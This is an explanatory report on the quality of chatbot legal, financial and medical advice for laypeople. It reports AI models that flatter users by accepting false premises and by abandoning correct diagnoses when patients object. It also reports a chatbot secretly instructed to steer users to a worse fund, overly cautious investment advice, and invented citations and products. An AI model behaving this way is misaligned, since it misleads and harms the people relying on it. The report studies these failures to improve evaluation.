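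This is nearly the opposite of the pattern in medicine, where some of the latest ChatGPT versions sent almost everyone to a doctor. Company policy may explain part of the change. In its 2023 written principles for Claude, Anthropic instructed it to suggest asking a lawyer instead of appearing to give specific legal advice. In the 2026 version, Anthropic compares Claude to a brilliant friend with a lawyer's knowledge. In the audit, Claude Haiku 4.5, released under the older approach, gave far less legal advice than Claude Fable 5, released after the change.

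### What people ask chatbots about their disputes

About one in six UK adults with a recent legal dispute have used a chatbot for help with it. JUSTICE's *What AI Chatbots Can Teach Us About Unmet Legal Needs* describes a survey of 3,287 UK adults by the legal charity and the Administrative Fairness Lab, a research group. Of the 1,428 who had had a dispute in the previous two years, 233 (16.3%) had used a chatbot for help with it. The share was 26% among 18- to 24-year-olds and 10% among people aged 55 to 64.

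Seventy-seven of the users shared their real conversations. They asked about faulty goods, evictions, dismissals, debts and divorce. Many wanted a chatbot to draft a complaint or explain legal language. One pasted in an email from their solicitor and asked for it in "normal person language", and another asked for a script for a phone call with a bailiff. These tasks carry less risk than deciding whether to sue, because the user can often tell whether a letter says what they meant.

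Some requests were harder to answer safely. JUSTICE's *One in six people with a legal problem turning to AI* (2026) quotes a tenant who wrote that the landlord was "claiming for all of my deposit" and asked what to do. The answer could depend on whether the landlord had placed the deposit in a protection scheme within 30 days, which many tenants would not think to mention.

Other users wanted reassurance. One felt "lost and powerless" about possibly losing a job, and another asked the chatbot whether it agreed that they had a medical negligence claim. Based on other research, the researchers worry that a friendly, validating chatbot may make more mistakes and reinforce false beliefs, especially with people who sound vulnerable. They did not grade the replies in the shared conversations, so the study does not show how often the chatbots were wrong or agreed too readily.

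Only 6% of chatbot users, about 14 people, relied on AI alone. Chatbot users consulted 3.7 sources on average, compared with 1.9 for others. They were less likely than others to have seen a solicitor (33.9% against 44.6%) but somewhat more likely to have contacted Citizens Advice or a legal helpline. The survey cannot show whether chatbots kept people away from solicitors, because people with smaller disputes or less money may have been more likely to use a chatbot.

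### Which advice would people act on?

People are slightly more willing to act on a chatbot's legal advice than on a lawyer's when they don't know who wrote it. Schneiders and colleagues collected answers to 18 questions about traffic, planning and property law from GPT-4o and three UK lawyers. In the first experiment, 100 people each read nine answers from each source and rated from 1 to 9 how confident they would feel acting on them.

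| Average confidence in acting on the advice | GPT-4o | Lawyers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First experiment, source hidden | 7.23 | 6.74 |
| First experiment, source shown | 7.42 | 7.30 |
| Second experiment, source hidden | 7.08 | 6.82 |

The preference was small, and there was no significant difference when people knew the source. A second experiment with 78 people found the same preference when the source was hidden. In a third, 110 people tried to tell the AI's answers from the lawyers'. Given one of each, they would rate the lawyer's answer as more likely to come from a lawyer about 59% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing.

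GPT-4o's answers were shorter but used more complex language, which some readers may have mistaken for quality. The format also put the lawyers at a disadvantage, since they don't normally give advice in one paragraph. The researchers did not check whether the advice was correct, and no one had to act on it.

A homeowner asked about a fence after the council had rejected its colour and material. GPT-4o advised following the council's instructions. A lawyer answering the same question said that a fence of the permitted height needs no planning permission, whatever its colour, unless special rules apply, such as those for listed houses or conservation areas. If the lawyer was right, GPT-4o's cautious advice could lead the homeowner to give up a legal fence.

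Interviews by students at Stanford Law School (2024) suggest that people may rely on details from a chatbot even when they say they don't trust it. In autumn 2023, 43 adults used a chatbot to respond to an imaginary eviction notice. Their average trust in the tool rose from 2.3 to 3.4 out of 6. Several who said they didn't trust it still seemed to accept specific facts, such as the number of days an ordinance required. They sent an average of 1.6 messages, and one person typed only "renters rights", without naming a state. Most planned to call or write to someone next, which could give them a chance to catch a wrong deadline.

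### More people in court without a lawyer

*Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (Shah and Levy, 2026) is the largest study of what happens in court. The researchers, from MIT and the University of Southern California, analysed more than 4.5 million US federal civil cases, excluding those brought by prisoners. They also tested 1,600 complaints (the documents that start a lawsuit) for AI-written text.

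| Year | Self-represented cases | Share of all cases | Complaints with AI-written text |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before 2023 | 23,210 a year | about 11% | 0.1% |
| 2023 | 27,370 | 11.4% | 1.0% |
| 2024 | 31,478 | 14.5% | 3.5% |
| 2025 | 41,490 | 16.8% | 10.5% |

The case figures cover fiscal years, which end in September, and the text figures cover calendar years. The share of complaints with AI-written text reached 18% in early 2026. According to eDiscovery Today's *Spike in Pro Se Filings* (2026), people without lawyers had filed another 29,323 cases in 2026 by May.

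Shah and Levy randomly sampled 200 complaints from each year between 2019 and 2026 and checked them for AI-written text with Pangram, a commercial detector. It flagged only one of the 800 from before 2023, so false alarms seem rare. But the sample includes complaints by lawyers, who are over-represented in the public archive it came from, so the 18% is not the share of self-represented people who use AI, which could well be higher.

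Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* argues that the study gives AI too much credit for the increase. Household debt was also rising, and federal agencies were bringing fewer cases on behalf of the public. Debt explains the increase poorly, because people in debt usually get sued, and nearly all the growth came from people starting lawsuits. Cuts in federal enforcement explain it better, especially for 2025. Shah and Levy say they have not identified a causal effect, although their conclusion calls the increase "technology-driven".

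Zhang, Esposito and Yang, who work for an AI company, used prisoners' petitions as a comparison. Self-representation rose 6.6 percentage points more in other cases than in these petitions, or 5.7 points more after adjusting for earlier trends. A change affecting all federal cases is therefore an unlikely explanation, but the comparison does not rule out economic or political pressures that mainly affected people outside prison.

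Success rates for people without lawyers have hardly changed since AI became available. Shah and Levy looked at self-represented cases that ended within 180 days. Judges dismissed about 60% before AI and 63% afterwards, while settlements rose from about 20% to 23%. Clear losses fell from 19% to 13%, and clear wins stayed below 1%. Some settlements may have been good results for the people without lawyers, but the data do not include their terms. Cases that take longer than 180 days might also end differently.

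A second study, Cohen-Sasson's *The New Pro Se* (2026), found worse results for complaints that looked AI-written. It examined self-represented plaintiffs' complaints in civil rights and certain other cases, and used writing style to identify those that seemed AI-written. These complaints cited more legal authorities than the rest, but courts dismissed 61.1% of them, compared with 53.6% of the others. The plaintiffs who filed them were no more likely to win. AI may have made these complaints worse, or people with weaker cases may have been more likely to use it.

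A low success rate does not prove that chatbots made people worse off. In a model by Zhang, Esposito and Yang, people represent themselves if the expected gain exceeds the cost of the work. Suppose a woman has a 5% chance of winning $20,000, worth $1,000 on average. Filing costs $405, and she values the work of preparing the case at $2,000, so she would not sue. If a chatbot cuts that work to $400, her total cost falls to $805 and suing becomes worthwhile, even though she will probably lose. But if her real chance is 2% and the chatbot leads her to think it is 5%, she will sue at a total cost of $805 for an average gain of $400.

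### Invented citations

Language models can invent a court case and cite it with plausible party names, a court and a page number. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the French business school HEC Paris, maintains a database of court decisions in which a party relied on AI-invented material. In October, the legal data company Vaquill (2026) counted 2,184 decisions in the database, 1,492 of them from the United States. People without lawyers were responsible for 885 of the US entries (59%), and lawyers for 587. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) reported almost the same split in June, when the US total was 1,058.

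Canadian figures show a larger share. Law360 Canada reports that 87 of 111 decisions involving fictitious cases (78.4%) concerned submissions by people without lawyers.

These figures cannot give an error rate, because no one knows how many people used AI in court and cited only real cases, or how many fake citations went unnoticed. Lawyers account for hundreds of the entries, which shows that legal training does not prevent the mistake if no one checks the source. A layperson can search for a case by name, but it is harder to notice that a real case has been overturned or does not support the argument. Charlotin records examples of both.

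Courts often let people without lawyers off with a warning over their use of AI, but not always. In January 2026, one US judge struck out a litigant's filings and another recommended permanently dismissing a case. Bloomberg Government's *Big Law Grapples With AI-Fueled Pro Se Surge, Rising Legal Costs* counted at least 24 self-represented people in the US whom courts had fined over their use of AI.

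### Two tenants

A client came to a housing clinic at the University of Sussex with nine legal claims against her landlord, apparently drawn up with AI. *Your Landlord Has a Solicitor. You Have ChatGPT. We Need to Talk* (Bouzekrai, 2026), written by a law student who worked on the case, reports that the claims included late protection of her deposit, missing safety certificates, removed furniture and noise, in a dispute dating back to 2022. The problems were real and the client presented them clearly, but some of the advice was incomplete or subtly wrong, and only the deposit claim was still feasible.

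The AI found one claim worth pursuing, which the client might have missed on her own, but it also gave her eight that were not feasible and no reliable way to tell which one to pursue. Participants in the Oxford medical trial had the same difficulty when a chatbot listed several conditions and they had to choose one. If the client had gone to court with all nine claims, she would have spent time and perhaps money on the eight that were not feasible. The clinic compared each claim with the facts and with the legal remedies still available to her, which the AI had not done.

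Lynn White, a tenant in Long Beach, California, had a much better result. According to Marcus, in *The new public defender*, White was behind on payments for her mobile home and lost her first eviction case with a court-appointed attorney. She represented herself on appeal, using ChatGPT and Perplexity to look for errors in the judge's decisions, research earlier cases and draft her responses. She got the eviction overturned and avoided more than $70,000 in penalties and overdue rent.

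White's success shows that AI can help a layperson win a serious case, but it is weak evidence of her chances beforehand, because tenants who use the same tools and lose seldom make the news. Her task was also narrower than the Sussex client's, because a court had already decided which facts and legal issues mattered, and the chatbots could examine its written decisions. The Sussex client had years of grievances and needed someone to tell her which one to pursue.

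## How good is AI financial advice for ordinary savers and borrowers?

Chatbots explain financial products well and give mostly sensible general guidance on saving and investing. They are less reliable on current rules, and the portfolios they recommend depend heavily on the user's answer to a single question about risk.

The evidence on AI financial advice is thinner than on AI medical advice. Researchers have mostly examined what chatbots recommend to invented or simulated clients, rather than what happens to people who take the advice. They have studied investing far more than debt, mortgages or insurance. Many financial questions also have no agreed right answer. Good advisers may disagree, for example, about how much a 40-year-old should hold in shares. According to MIT Sloan, the economist Taha Choukhmane sees this lack of clear benchmarks as the main challenge for AI financial advice.

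### Facts, guidance and personal recommendations

People can ask AI for a fact, such as how much they can pay this year into an ISA, a British account in which savings and investments grow free of tax. They can also ask for guidance on options, such as the pros and cons of overpaying a mortgage, or for a personal recommendation, such as which fund to buy.

A chatbot can get a fact wrong by relying on text that is out of date or describes another country's rules. Its guidance often fails when it accepts a false premise in the user's question. Even if every fact is correct, its recommendation can be bad, because a good recommendation depends on things the user may not have mentioned, such as expensive credit card debt or a fear of losing money.

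A suitable investment recommendation must reflect the client's risk tolerance, age, income, investment horizon and need for ready cash (Ross and Lo, 2026, *One Size Fits None*), so regulated advisers have to find these out. A regulated automated adviser, or robo-adviser, collects such details through a fixed questionnaire and uses the answers to build a portfolio, so, like a symptom checker, it doesn't rely on the user to know what matters. A chatbot can ask the same questions, but it can also recommend a fund without asking any.

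*Same Person, Different Advice* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that robo-advisers turn short questionnaires into portfolios in very different ways, so using a questionnaire does not guarantee good advice.

### The Which? tests

In November 2025 the UK consumer group Which? published a test of six AI tools on 40 common questions about money, law, health, consumer rights and travel. Its experts marked each answer for accuracy, relevance, clarity, usefulness and ethical responsibility, which included warning users to seek professional advice. Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, appeared for only 28 of the questions, so the experts marked 228 answers in all.

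Which? ran a second test in 2026, with 15 questions about personal finance and the free versions of five tools.

| Tool | 2025 score, all topics | 2026 score, money only | 2026 accuracy mark |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Perplexity | 71% | 60% | 58% |
| Google AI Overviews | 70% | 63% | 61% |
| Gemini | 69% | 68% | 67% |
| Copilot | 68% | 66% | 66% |
| ChatGPT | 64% | 60% | 58% |
| Meta AI | 55% | not tested | not tested |

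These are average marks, so 58% for accuracy does not mean 42% of the answers were wrong. Perplexity came first in one test and joint last in the other, which suggests small gaps between tools mean little. Google objected that 15 questions were too few to be representative. OpenAI said its own tests of ChatGPT with web search switched on gave different results. Which? did not give the questions to human advisers, so the scores don't show whether people would get better answers from them.

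The tools did best in 2026 on questions with settled answers, such as how equity release (borrowing against a home, usually in later life) works. They did worse when the answer had changed. Copilot and Google quoted capital gains tax rates that had not applied since October 2024, and ChatGPT directed a user with a lost pension to a service that no longer exists. ChatGPT also invented a product when asked for the best savings rates.

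Some answers applied to the wrong country. When the researchers asked about travel insurance for existing medical conditions without saying they were in Britain, ChatGPT and Gemini said that insurers look back 60 to 180 days. British insurers generally ask about at least the past two to five years. Someone who relied on the shorter period could fail to declare an illness and discover the mistake only when the insurer rejected a claim.

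Several answers also steered users towards companies that could cost them money. In 2025, ChatGPT and Perplexity listed the free government service for tax refunds alongside companies that charge high fees. In 2026, Copilot showed an advertisement for a company offering quick cash for homes, which often means selling for less.

### The £25,000 ISA question

In the 2025 test, the researchers planted a mistake in one question: "How should I invest my £25k annual ISA allowance?" The allowance was £20,000. A good answer would first correct the figure, because the saver cannot legally put the other £5,000 into an ISA that year. It would then explain where else that money could go, and ask when the saver might need it and whether they have debts to clear.

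ChatGPT and Copilot missed the mistake and explained how to invest the full £25,000. A saver who followed their advice could break the tax authority's rules. Laughlin reports in *Can you trust AI?* that Gemini, Meta AI and Perplexity all corrected the figure, and that Meta AI and Perplexity also suggested what to do with the extra £5,000. Meta AI had the lowest overall score in the test, so a tool that scores poorly overall can still answer a particular question well.

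A saver can check an ISA limit in a minute on a government website, but has little reason to unless they suspect the figure is wrong. This saver put the wrong figure in the question, much as the woman with the sudden headache wrote "bad migraine". The limit can also change. In the 2026 test, Copilot mentioned an upcoming cut to the allowance, so an answer saved from an earlier year may no longer be safe to use.

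### Over-caution and under-referral

In medicine, over-caution usually means sending people to a professional they don't need. In investing, it means recommending less risk than the person's aims and time horizon justify, such as keeping a 30-year-old's pension in cash. Under-referral means failing to suggest a professional when a decision is large or hard to reverse, or when someone needs specialist help with debts they cannot pay. A chatbot can therefore be over-cautious and under-refer in the same answer, by recommending a very safe portfolio without suggesting that the user see an adviser.

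Laughlin was surprised by how rarely the tools in the 2025 test recommended a registered professional for legal and financial questions. In the 2026 test, marks for ethical responsibility ranged from 47% for Perplexity to 69% for Gemini. Neither test's results include the number of users who needed a referral and did not get one, which researchers would need for a comparison with medical triage.

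There is little evidence on how well AI answers even basic questions from borrowers. When Which? asked how much it could borrow for a mortgage, ChatGPT, Copilot and Perplexity prompted for details including salary and deposit. Gemini and Google at first prompted only for salary. An estimate based on salary alone would miss a car loan or credit card balance, which can greatly reduce what a bank will lend.

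### How much depends on one answer about risk?

Ross and Lo had four OpenAI models build portfolios for 1,000 invented client profiles from a menu of 20 investment products. They then trained simple statistical models to predict each portfolio from the client's details. In most cases, the client's stated risk tolerance accounted for 57% to 88% of the predictive weight, and income hardly mattered. GPT-5.4, the most capable of the four, used the details more evenly.

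The portfolios were moderately diversified, about as spread out as money split equally among five or six products. Having the models search the web first improved diversification, but with the three newer models it also made different clients' portfolios more alike.

Relying so heavily on stated risk tolerance matters more because many people change their answer. In a US government survey, households chose one of four statements about risk, and 41% chose a different one when asked again two years later. Bakshi and colleagues gave seven recent models the details of 800 of these households twice, changing only the answer about risk. Among households whose answer had changed, the recommended share of savings in stocks rose or fell by 24 to 35 percentage points, depending on the model.

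In this test, repeating exactly the same prompt moved the advice by only 0.6 to 4.2 points. The advice swung more when the client ticked a different box, and rewording the prompt, for instance by adding a duty to act in the client's best interest, barely changed the size of those swings.

Advice should respond to the client's answer to some extent, and a formula from psychological testing suggests how far. Let ρ be the answer's reliability, measured by how well people's first and second answers agree, and let R² be the share of the variation in answers that age, wealth and other facts already predict. The weight the answer deserves is:

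(ρ − R²) / (1 − R²)

Here ρ was 0.47 and R² was 0.21, which gives (0.47 − 0.21) / (1 − 0.21), or about 0.33. If a client's answer changes by one level, the adviser should therefore change its estimate of the client's true attitude by only about a third of a level. The models' advice changed 2.4 to 3.3 times as much as this discount allows.

That comparison makes the debatable assumption that a changed answer is measurement error. The two interviews took place before and after the 2008 financial crisis, which may have changed some people's attitudes. However, changing the answer had similar effects in a second group, who had answered six months apart with no crisis in between. Even if answers were far more reliable than studies suggest (ρ = 0.8), six of the seven models would still overreact. The researchers do not say that human advisers would do better.

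Asking the client about an answer that differs from their previous one solves most of the problem. In a scripted test where the chatbot did this, the average swing in its advice fell from 33.5 points to 1.9 when the client said they had picked the wrong statement, and the advice still responded fully to changes the client confirmed. Simply warning the models that such answers are unreliable worked badly. It raised the average share of savings they put in stocks from 4% to 22% for clients who had said they would take no risk at all.

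### Following a chatbot's advice for a lifetime

In *AI Financial Advice*, Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026) used questions from ordinary people instead of invented profiles. They asked 1,000 US adults to describe their finances to a chatbot and request advice on spending and investing. Then they simulated people who follow GPT-5.2's advice every year from age 22. For each year, the simulation picked a question from a participant of similar age, income and employment, replaced the figures with the simulated person's, and turned the reply into amounts to spend, save and invest.

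The descriptions people gave the chatbot averaged just 43 words, and only about a third included a dollar amount, according to an earlier version of the study by Choukhmane and colleagues. But GPT-5.2 often raised important subjects that users had left out. Ready cash or emergency savings came up in 83% of its answers, though only 6% of people had mentioned them.

In one example, GPT-5.2 advised a 22-year-old earning $29,480 to build an emergency fund, pay off any high-interest debt before investing, and claim the full employer contribution to a pension. It had not asked whether the person had any debt, but the advice is still useful because people usually know whether they owe money on a credit card, whereas a patient may not know whether a symptom is dangerous.

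Following the advice would leave most people better prepared, judged by standard economic theory. A third of survey respondents owned no shares, and in every age group more than a fifth had less than $10,000 in savings and investments. In the simulation, nearly everyone had passed $10,000 by age 30 and later owned shares, mostly through diversified funds. The proportion in shares averaged about 65% and fell after age 45, in line with that theory.

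The advice was cruder in its details. About 30% of the recommended saving rates were multiples of 10%. After losing a job, simulated people cut their spending by about half even when they had savings to draw on, and in retirement they spent too little of their wealth. The economists' model reproduced this behaviour only if people valued next year's spending about 4% more than this year's, whereas most people prefer to have things sooner. A longer prompt, written by the researchers with full financial details, produced smoother spending, but few members of the public would write one.

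The simulation assumes that people follow the advice every year. It also leaves out housing, insurance and borrowing, so it cannot show whether GPT-5.2 would help someone choose a mortgage or deal with arrears.

### Sex, age and financial knowledge

The same study separated the effect of a user's stated sex from the effect of how men and women write. The researchers randomly added "I am a man" or "I am a woman" to questions that did not reveal the writer's sex. Labelling the writer as a woman lowered the recommended share of risky assets by 0.54 percentage points. Questions written by women lowered it by another 0.92 points, whichever label they carried. Adding a person's race made essentially no difference.

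The label would shift $540 of a $100,000 portfolio. That is small compared with the effect of changing an answer about risk, but it can add up over a career. The advice led to wealth differences of about 4% to 6% at age 60 between groups defined by sex, financial knowledge or experience with AI. People with less financial knowledge got advice to hold fewer shares, so a chatbot may be least helpful to the people who most need guidance.

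Age also affects the advice, but mainly for people willing to take risks. In tests by Bakshi and colleagues, the models advised clients with the highest risk rating to hold about 85% in stocks if they were under 40 and 55% if they were 60 or over. At the lowest rating, two of the models recommended no stocks for clients of any age. A 25-year-old who is nervous about investing could therefore get a portfolio with almost no growth for a retirement 40 years away.

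### Chatbots compared with professional advisers

King's College London's *AI investment advice may sacrifice returns without reducing risk* (2026) compares 190 professional advisers with nine language models. Each chose one of seven portfolios for the same ten fictional clients. Most of the models recommended less risk than the advisers did, but this reduced long-term volatility only slightly. The most cautious set-up would turn £100,000 into about £189,100 over 20 years, compared with £230,700 for the advisers' average choice.

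The gap comes from growth of about 3.2% a year instead of 4.3%. An adviser's fee of 1% a year would nearly close it, reducing the client's result to £190,300. If the fee were above 1.03%, the client would do better with the free, overcautious chatbot. The calculation assumes that clients stay invested either way, but a good adviser might earn the fee by stopping a client from selling in a crash, or by spotting a tax or debt problem unrelated to the portfolio.

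The advisers are also an imperfect benchmark. An earlier draft of *Financial advice behavior* (Baeckström and Matkovskyy, 2025) found that advisers who held more shares tended to put their real clients into more shares. These advisers worked in private banking, and more than a third of their clients had over $30 million. The advisers' choices are therefore weak evidence of what suits someone with £3,000 in savings and a car loan.

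Some newer models recommended more risk than the advisers did, so users cannot assume that a chatbot's advice will be cautious. One version of GPT-5.2 closely matched the advisers overall.

### Do people follow the advice and end up better off?

*AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026) found that a chatbot can strongly improve or worsen investment choices. In the experiment, which used real but small payments, participants decided how much to invest in each of six periods, then chose between two funds that tracked the same imaginary index. Fund A charged 2 units per purchase and 9% of the final value, while Fund B charged 6 units per purchase and 3% of the final value.

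Which fund is better depends on the amount invested, whatever the market does. Fund A charges 2 units at purchase and takes 9% of the result, while Fund B charges 6 units and takes 3%. For someone who invests 100 units, Fund A is equivalent to keeping 89.2 units before growth and Fund B to keeping 91.2. For someone who invests 45 units, Fund A is better, with 39.1 units against 37.8. The researchers secretly instructed the chatbot to promote one of the two funds, chosen at random.

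| Source of advice | Chose the better fund when the adviser promoted it | Chose the better fund when the adviser promoted the worse one |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chatbot, presented neutrally | 87% | 34% |
| Chatbot, presented as the bank's | 90% | 35% |
| Another participant, paid to persuade | 80% | 49% |

Without advice, 64% chose the better fund. Telling people that the bank had a financial interest in their choice did not make them significantly more resistant to its chatbot. The underlying model, GPT-5 mini, identified the better fund 99% of the time when simply asked to, so an impartial chatbot could probably have helped most people. The experiment did not test one, because every chatbot had instructions to promote a fund.

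*Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?* (2025) reports another experiment, in which a personalised chatbot improved people's investment decisions, but only when it had accurate information about their preferences. Participants could not tell it apart from a chatbot that treated everyone the same.

Evidence from real savers is much weaker. The Star-Telegram reports a study in which workers who used AI tools for advice were 75% more likely to be saving for retirement than workers who sought no advice. But people who seek advice may already be more inclined to save, and the study grouped chatbots with robo-advisers and banks' own AI agents.

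### Why financial mistakes can stay hidden for years

People discover some mistakes quickly, such as when a lender turns down their mortgage application or the tax authority writes to them about a late return. But a poor investment recommendation may go unnoticed for decades.

Suppose a chatbot recommends a fund that charges 1% a year more than an otherwise identical one, so that £100,000 grows by 4% a year instead of 5%. After one year the saver has £1,000 less, which is easy to miss among the ordinary ups and downs of the market. After 30 years the saver has about £324,000 instead of about £432,000. The saver sees only the smaller figure, and by then has little time left to make up the difference.

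Luck makes bad advice even harder to recognise. Someone who follows a chatbot's advice to put all their savings into one company's shares may double their money and conclude that the chatbot was right. A sensible portfolio can also lose money in a crash, which may lead its owner to blame the advice. Researchers therefore have to judge a recommendation by what was knowable when the chatbot gave it.

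Surveys of self-reported losses will miss most of this harm. PBS News' *When managing your money, take a chatbot’s ‘confidence’ with a grain of salt* (2026) cites a survey of 2,000 US adults in which 19% said they had lost more than $100 by following a chatbot's financial advice. The survey came from Pearl.com, a platform for professional services, which has a commercial reason to highlight such losses. But the survey could also have missed people who lost far more. For example, someone who kept a pension in cash for 20 years on a chatbot's advice might not count the missed investment growth as a loss.

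## Which properties of a model matter more when no expert checks it?

Once a model has most of the knowledge it needs, the safety of its advice depends more on how it deals with the person asking. It has to find out what they omitted, correct what they got wrong, show how far they can trust the answer and make the next step clear, because no expert will do so afterwards. Recent models have improved at some of this, but they often correct a mistaken belief and then give advice that assumes the belief is true, and they drop correct diagnoses when a user objects.

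| What the expert did | What the model needs instead | How researchers can measure it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Asked for missing facts | Asks useful questions before advising | Accuracy after asking, compared with accuracy when given every fact |
| Corrected false premises | Corrects them and resists sycophancy | Share of false premises it corrects and does not build on; share of correct answers it keeps after an objection |
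| Rejected doubtful output | Calibration that a layperson can perceive | How much more users trust right answers than wrong ones |
| Looked past the way a client talks or writes | Stable advice | How often advice changes when only the wording does |
| Weighed the stakes | Knows when to refer | Missed and needless referrals, counted separately |
| Explained what to do | Clarity about the main action | Share of readers who can name the next step and its deadline |
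| Acted for the client | Loyalty to the user | How far a sponsor's interest changes the advice |

Experts also follow up and take responsibility, but those tasks depend more on companies and the law than on the model.

### How a checking expert changes the error rate

Suppose a model gives harmful advice in 5% of cases, and an expert who checks its answers catches 80% of these errors. Harmful advice then reaches only 1% of patients. Without the expert, the model would need an error rate of 1% to be equally safe. A hospital could therefore reasonably give its doctors a tool that would be unsafe on a public website.

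Users will catch some errors themselves, but perhaps not many. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024), people answered difficult multiple-choice questions after reading a model's answer and explanation. They agreed with the model 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time and the model 39%, so their changes made the results slightly worse. The study used old models and questions from many academic subjects, and people might do better with questions about their own lives.

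*People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar result for medical answers. The researchers took 150 questions from a website where doctors answer patients, and had GPT-3 answer them too. Four physicians judged the AI's answers, and the researchers classed 44% as low in accuracy. Members of the public then read a selection of the AI's and doctors' answers without knowing who had written each one. They considered 95% of the accurate AI answers valid, 87% of the inaccurate ones and 81% of the doctors'. They were also about as willing to follow the inaccurate answers as the doctors'.

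GPT-3 is long obsolete, and the "low in accuracy" group included answers that most of the physicians had marked "maybe". But laypeople may not get better at judging answers as models improve, since the remaining errors could be harder to spot.

### Why extra knowledge helps less once a model has plenty

*Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) tested a mid-sized Qwen model on medical questions, once with all the patient's information and once with only part of it. The model could not ask for more. It scored 91% with full information and 69% with partial information. Leaving out facts therefore lowered its score by 22 percentage points, while perfect medical knowledge could have raised the higher score by at most 9.

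The accuracy lost when information is missing varies between tests. *MedClarify* (2026) found that missing key information raised diagnostic errors by up to 10 to 15 points. A developer whose model already scores above 90% on complete cases may help the public more by improving the questions the model asks than by adding medical facts.

Knowledge also does not guarantee the other properties. When Gourabathina and colleagues compared five models with physicians, Google's medical model MedGemma was the least accurate on the original cases, but its accuracy changed the least when they altered the wording. *When Correct Beliefs Collapse* (2026) cites a test of models that read medical images, in which a model's tendency to defer to a user's opinion was only weakly related to its diagnostic accuracy.

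Knowledge still matters, because a model cannot correct a false premise without the relevant facts. Missing or outdated knowledge remains a common cause of bad advice in finance and law, where chatbots still quote expired tax rates and the wrong country's rules.

### Asking for missing facts

A good question helps distinguish between the likely explanations. *MedClarify* describes a system that lists possible diagnoses and then chooses follow-up questions that should reduce uncertainty about which is correct. Asking the woman who typed "bad migraine" how quickly the pain peaked would help distinguish a migraine from a bleed, but asking whether it was severe would not, because both can hurt badly. The system's questions substantially improved its diagnoses.

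Telling a model to ask questions may not improve its answers. *Decide, Ask, or Defer* (2026) cites MediQ, a 2024 benchmark on which models diagnosed less accurately when researchers told them to ask follow-up questions. A model that asks about the wrong thing gets little useful information, and may then treat the conversation as complete.

*AIPatient Arena* (2026) found that in simulated consultations based on health records, models often failed to ask about past illnesses and allergies, and seldom followed up when an answer was unclear. A doctor who reads such an interview before prescribing can ask about allergies, but someone deciding whether to take a relative's leftover antibiotics may not realise that the model should have asked about them.

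According to *A knowledge-guided agentic framework for mitigating patient-context ambiguity in health queries* (2026), without clarifying questions, models tend to give a generic answer or a list of plausible answers with caveats, which can confuse or mislead patients. Participants in the Oxford trial had trouble choosing from similar lists.

Researchers can score a model's questions by how much of the accuracy lost to missing facts they recover. If a model scores 91% with every fact, 69% with only some of them and 80% after asking questions, it has recovered half of the loss. This is a better measure than the number of questions, since a model can ask ten without getting any useful information.

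### Correcting false premises

Some false premises need only basic knowledge to correct. In *When helpfulness backfires*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2025) gave five models requests that treated two names for the same drug as different drugs. An example would be asking why acetaminophen is safer than Tylenol, a brand of acetaminophen. Earlier tests had shown that the models could match such names almost perfectly, but GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini went along with all 50 requests and produced false medical information. Llama 3 70B refused the most requests, 21 of the 50.

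The models had the knowledge but did not use it. When the researchers told GPT-4 and GPT-4o that they could refuse and reminded them to recall the facts about the drugs first, both models refused 94% of the requests and gave the right reason. Ordinary users will not write such a prompt, because anyone who knew the two drugs were the same would not ask the question.

Real patients' questions are harder. For *MedRedFlag*, Sambara, Mishra and colleagues (2026) searched 33,090 exchanges from a Reddit forum where doctors answer patients, and kept 1,103, about one in 30, in which the doctor had corrected an assumption and answered a different question from the one asked. They gave 100 of these questions to five models and measured whether the model corrected a false assumption and whether it still gave the advice the doctor had avoided giving. For a third measurement, they gave the model a list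 of the patient's false assumptions and asked it to answer with them in mind.

| Model | Corrected a false assumption | Still gave advice based on one | Still did so when given the list |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 88% | 73% | 60% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78% | 60% | 33% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 72% | 80% | 49% |
| MedGemma 27B | 71% | 74% | 40% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 50% | 74% | 39% |

The first two columns overlap heavily, since at least 61% of GPT-5's answers must have both corrected an assumption and given advice based on one. In an example based on a real post, a 67-year-old woman who takes insulin asked how to remove a splinter from a red toe. GPT-5 warned her not to remove it herself if the toe was red, then explained how to go about removing it. Diabetes can let a foot infection spread quickly, and the physicians on the research team wanted her to go to an emergency department.

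The last column is the strongest evidence that detecting the mistake is not enough to prevent the unwanted advice. Even with every false assumption spelled out, GPT-5 gave that advice for 60% of the questions. Sambara and colleagues suggest that training rewards models for answering the question as asked, whereas a doctor will sometimes decline to do so.

The scoring was strict, because an answer failed if it gave any instructions for removing the splinter, however strong its warning. GPT-5 helped build the dataset and judged the answers, though its judgements matched those of two physicians 93% of the time.

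### Resisting a user who disagrees

A correction is of little use if the model withdraws it when the user objects. In *The Patient Is Always Right?*, Manoranjan, Mock and colleagues (2026) tested nine models for this on 1,391 first-person cases. Each model first listed its five most likely diagnoses. A simulated patient then pushed back three times without adding any medical information. The patient might claim to have a condition similar to the correct one, an unrelated disease, a problem in an unrelated organ or a made-up illness.

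On average, the models adopted a patient's false belief about a specific disease as their leading diagnosis in 23.2% of conversations, and in 32.1% when that disease was close to the correct one. The rate was highest, at 43%, when the patient claimed to have a rare disease that doctors had dismissed.

Newer models did much better. The researchers chose Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna because they powered the free versions of Claude and ChatGPT. Sonnet 5 adopted the closest false diagnosis in 10.7% of conversations, and GPT-5.6 Luna did so in 15.7%. Sonnet 5 never adopted an invented illness, while GPT-5.6 Luna did so in 2.8% of conversations and the older Gemma 3 27B in 50%.

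Models also changed their diagnosis without adopting the one the patient suggested. When the patient expressed doubt without naming an illness, the leading diagnosis changed in 65% of conversations on average. GPT-5.6 Luna switched in 41.5% of conversations about the closest false diagnosis, usually to a third condition. Some of this is general instability, since Luna dropped 19.5% of its most confident diagnoses even when the patient only asked a neutral question.

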